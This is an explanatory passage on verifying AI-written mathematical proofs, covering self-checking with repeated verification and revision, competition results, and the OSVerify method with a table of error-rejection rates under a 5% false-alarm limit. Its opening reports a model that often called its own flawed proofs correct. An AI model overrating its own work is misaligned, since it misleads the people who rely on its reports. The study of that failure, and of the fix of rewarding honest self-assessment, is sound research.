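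When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it often called the proof correct even though a separate checker easily found flaws. They then based 24% of the model's reward on honest self-assessment and 76% on the proof itself.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. In each later round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its checks, and wrote one revision for each pair, making 512 revisions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If each revision also gets 64 checks, each round adds 32,768 checks.

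In expert grading, the model solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, which would be unlikely with an ordinary false-alarm rate. Even at 1% per check, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about 53% of the time if the checks were independent. But the search favours proofs that happen to pass, so this doesn't give a false-alarm rate for correct proofs in general.

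### Setting a limit on false alarms

Another approach is to set a limit on false alarms and then find as many errors as possible within it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) recommend this for research problems where models produce many candidate solutions, few of which are valid, and experts have time to read only some of them.

The OSVerify method separates finding possible errors from judging them. It splits a solution into parts and smaller parts, and a model searches each part for errors, with the full solution included for context. Using a second prompt, the model then considers each proposed error separately and classifies it 16 times as not real, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives, and the system rejects the solution if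 the score reaches a threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, where the system rejects valid solutions, but also lets more invalid solutions through. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that the system rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. The comparison method collects 16 verdicts from the model on the whole solution and also uses a threshold.

| Model and problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained judge |
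|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini, Putnam | 58.1% | 82.9% | Not tested |
| gpt-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 85.7% | Not tested |
| gpt-5-mini, research problems | 42.6% | 60.0% | Not tested |

Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using valid solutions from the test itself, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. They also tried rejecting a solution if any of 16 whole-solution checks flagged it. That rule reliably stayed within the 5% limit in only one of the six rows.

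The benefit for experts depends on how rare valid solutions are. If a share *p* of candidates is valid, the average number they must read for each valid one that gets through is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

If 1% of candidates are valid, experts working without a check read 100 candidates for each valid one. With gpt-oss-120b's rates on research problems, they read about 68 after whole-solution voting and 45 after OSVerify, but they never see 5% of the valid solutions. The tradeoff is different in a clinic, where most results are right and false alarms take up most of the reviewer's time.

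OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify with gpt-oss-120b, roughly half of them to judge the proposed errors. Using the same number of tokens for more votes catches fewer invalid solutions. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, with the same 5% limit, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions, compared with 86.2% for OSVerify and 94.8% for the version with a trained judge.

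The judging stage also works with other checkers, such as the method from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which checks a proof in self-contained blocks. That method couldn't reject any invalid solutions by repeated votes without also rejecting a valid one. With its proposed errors judged separately, it rejected 92.6% of invalid solutions and no valid ones.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions held after revision. The confirmed mistakes show that the method can detect subtle errors, but they don't show whether its flags are usually right, because they leave out any false alarms.
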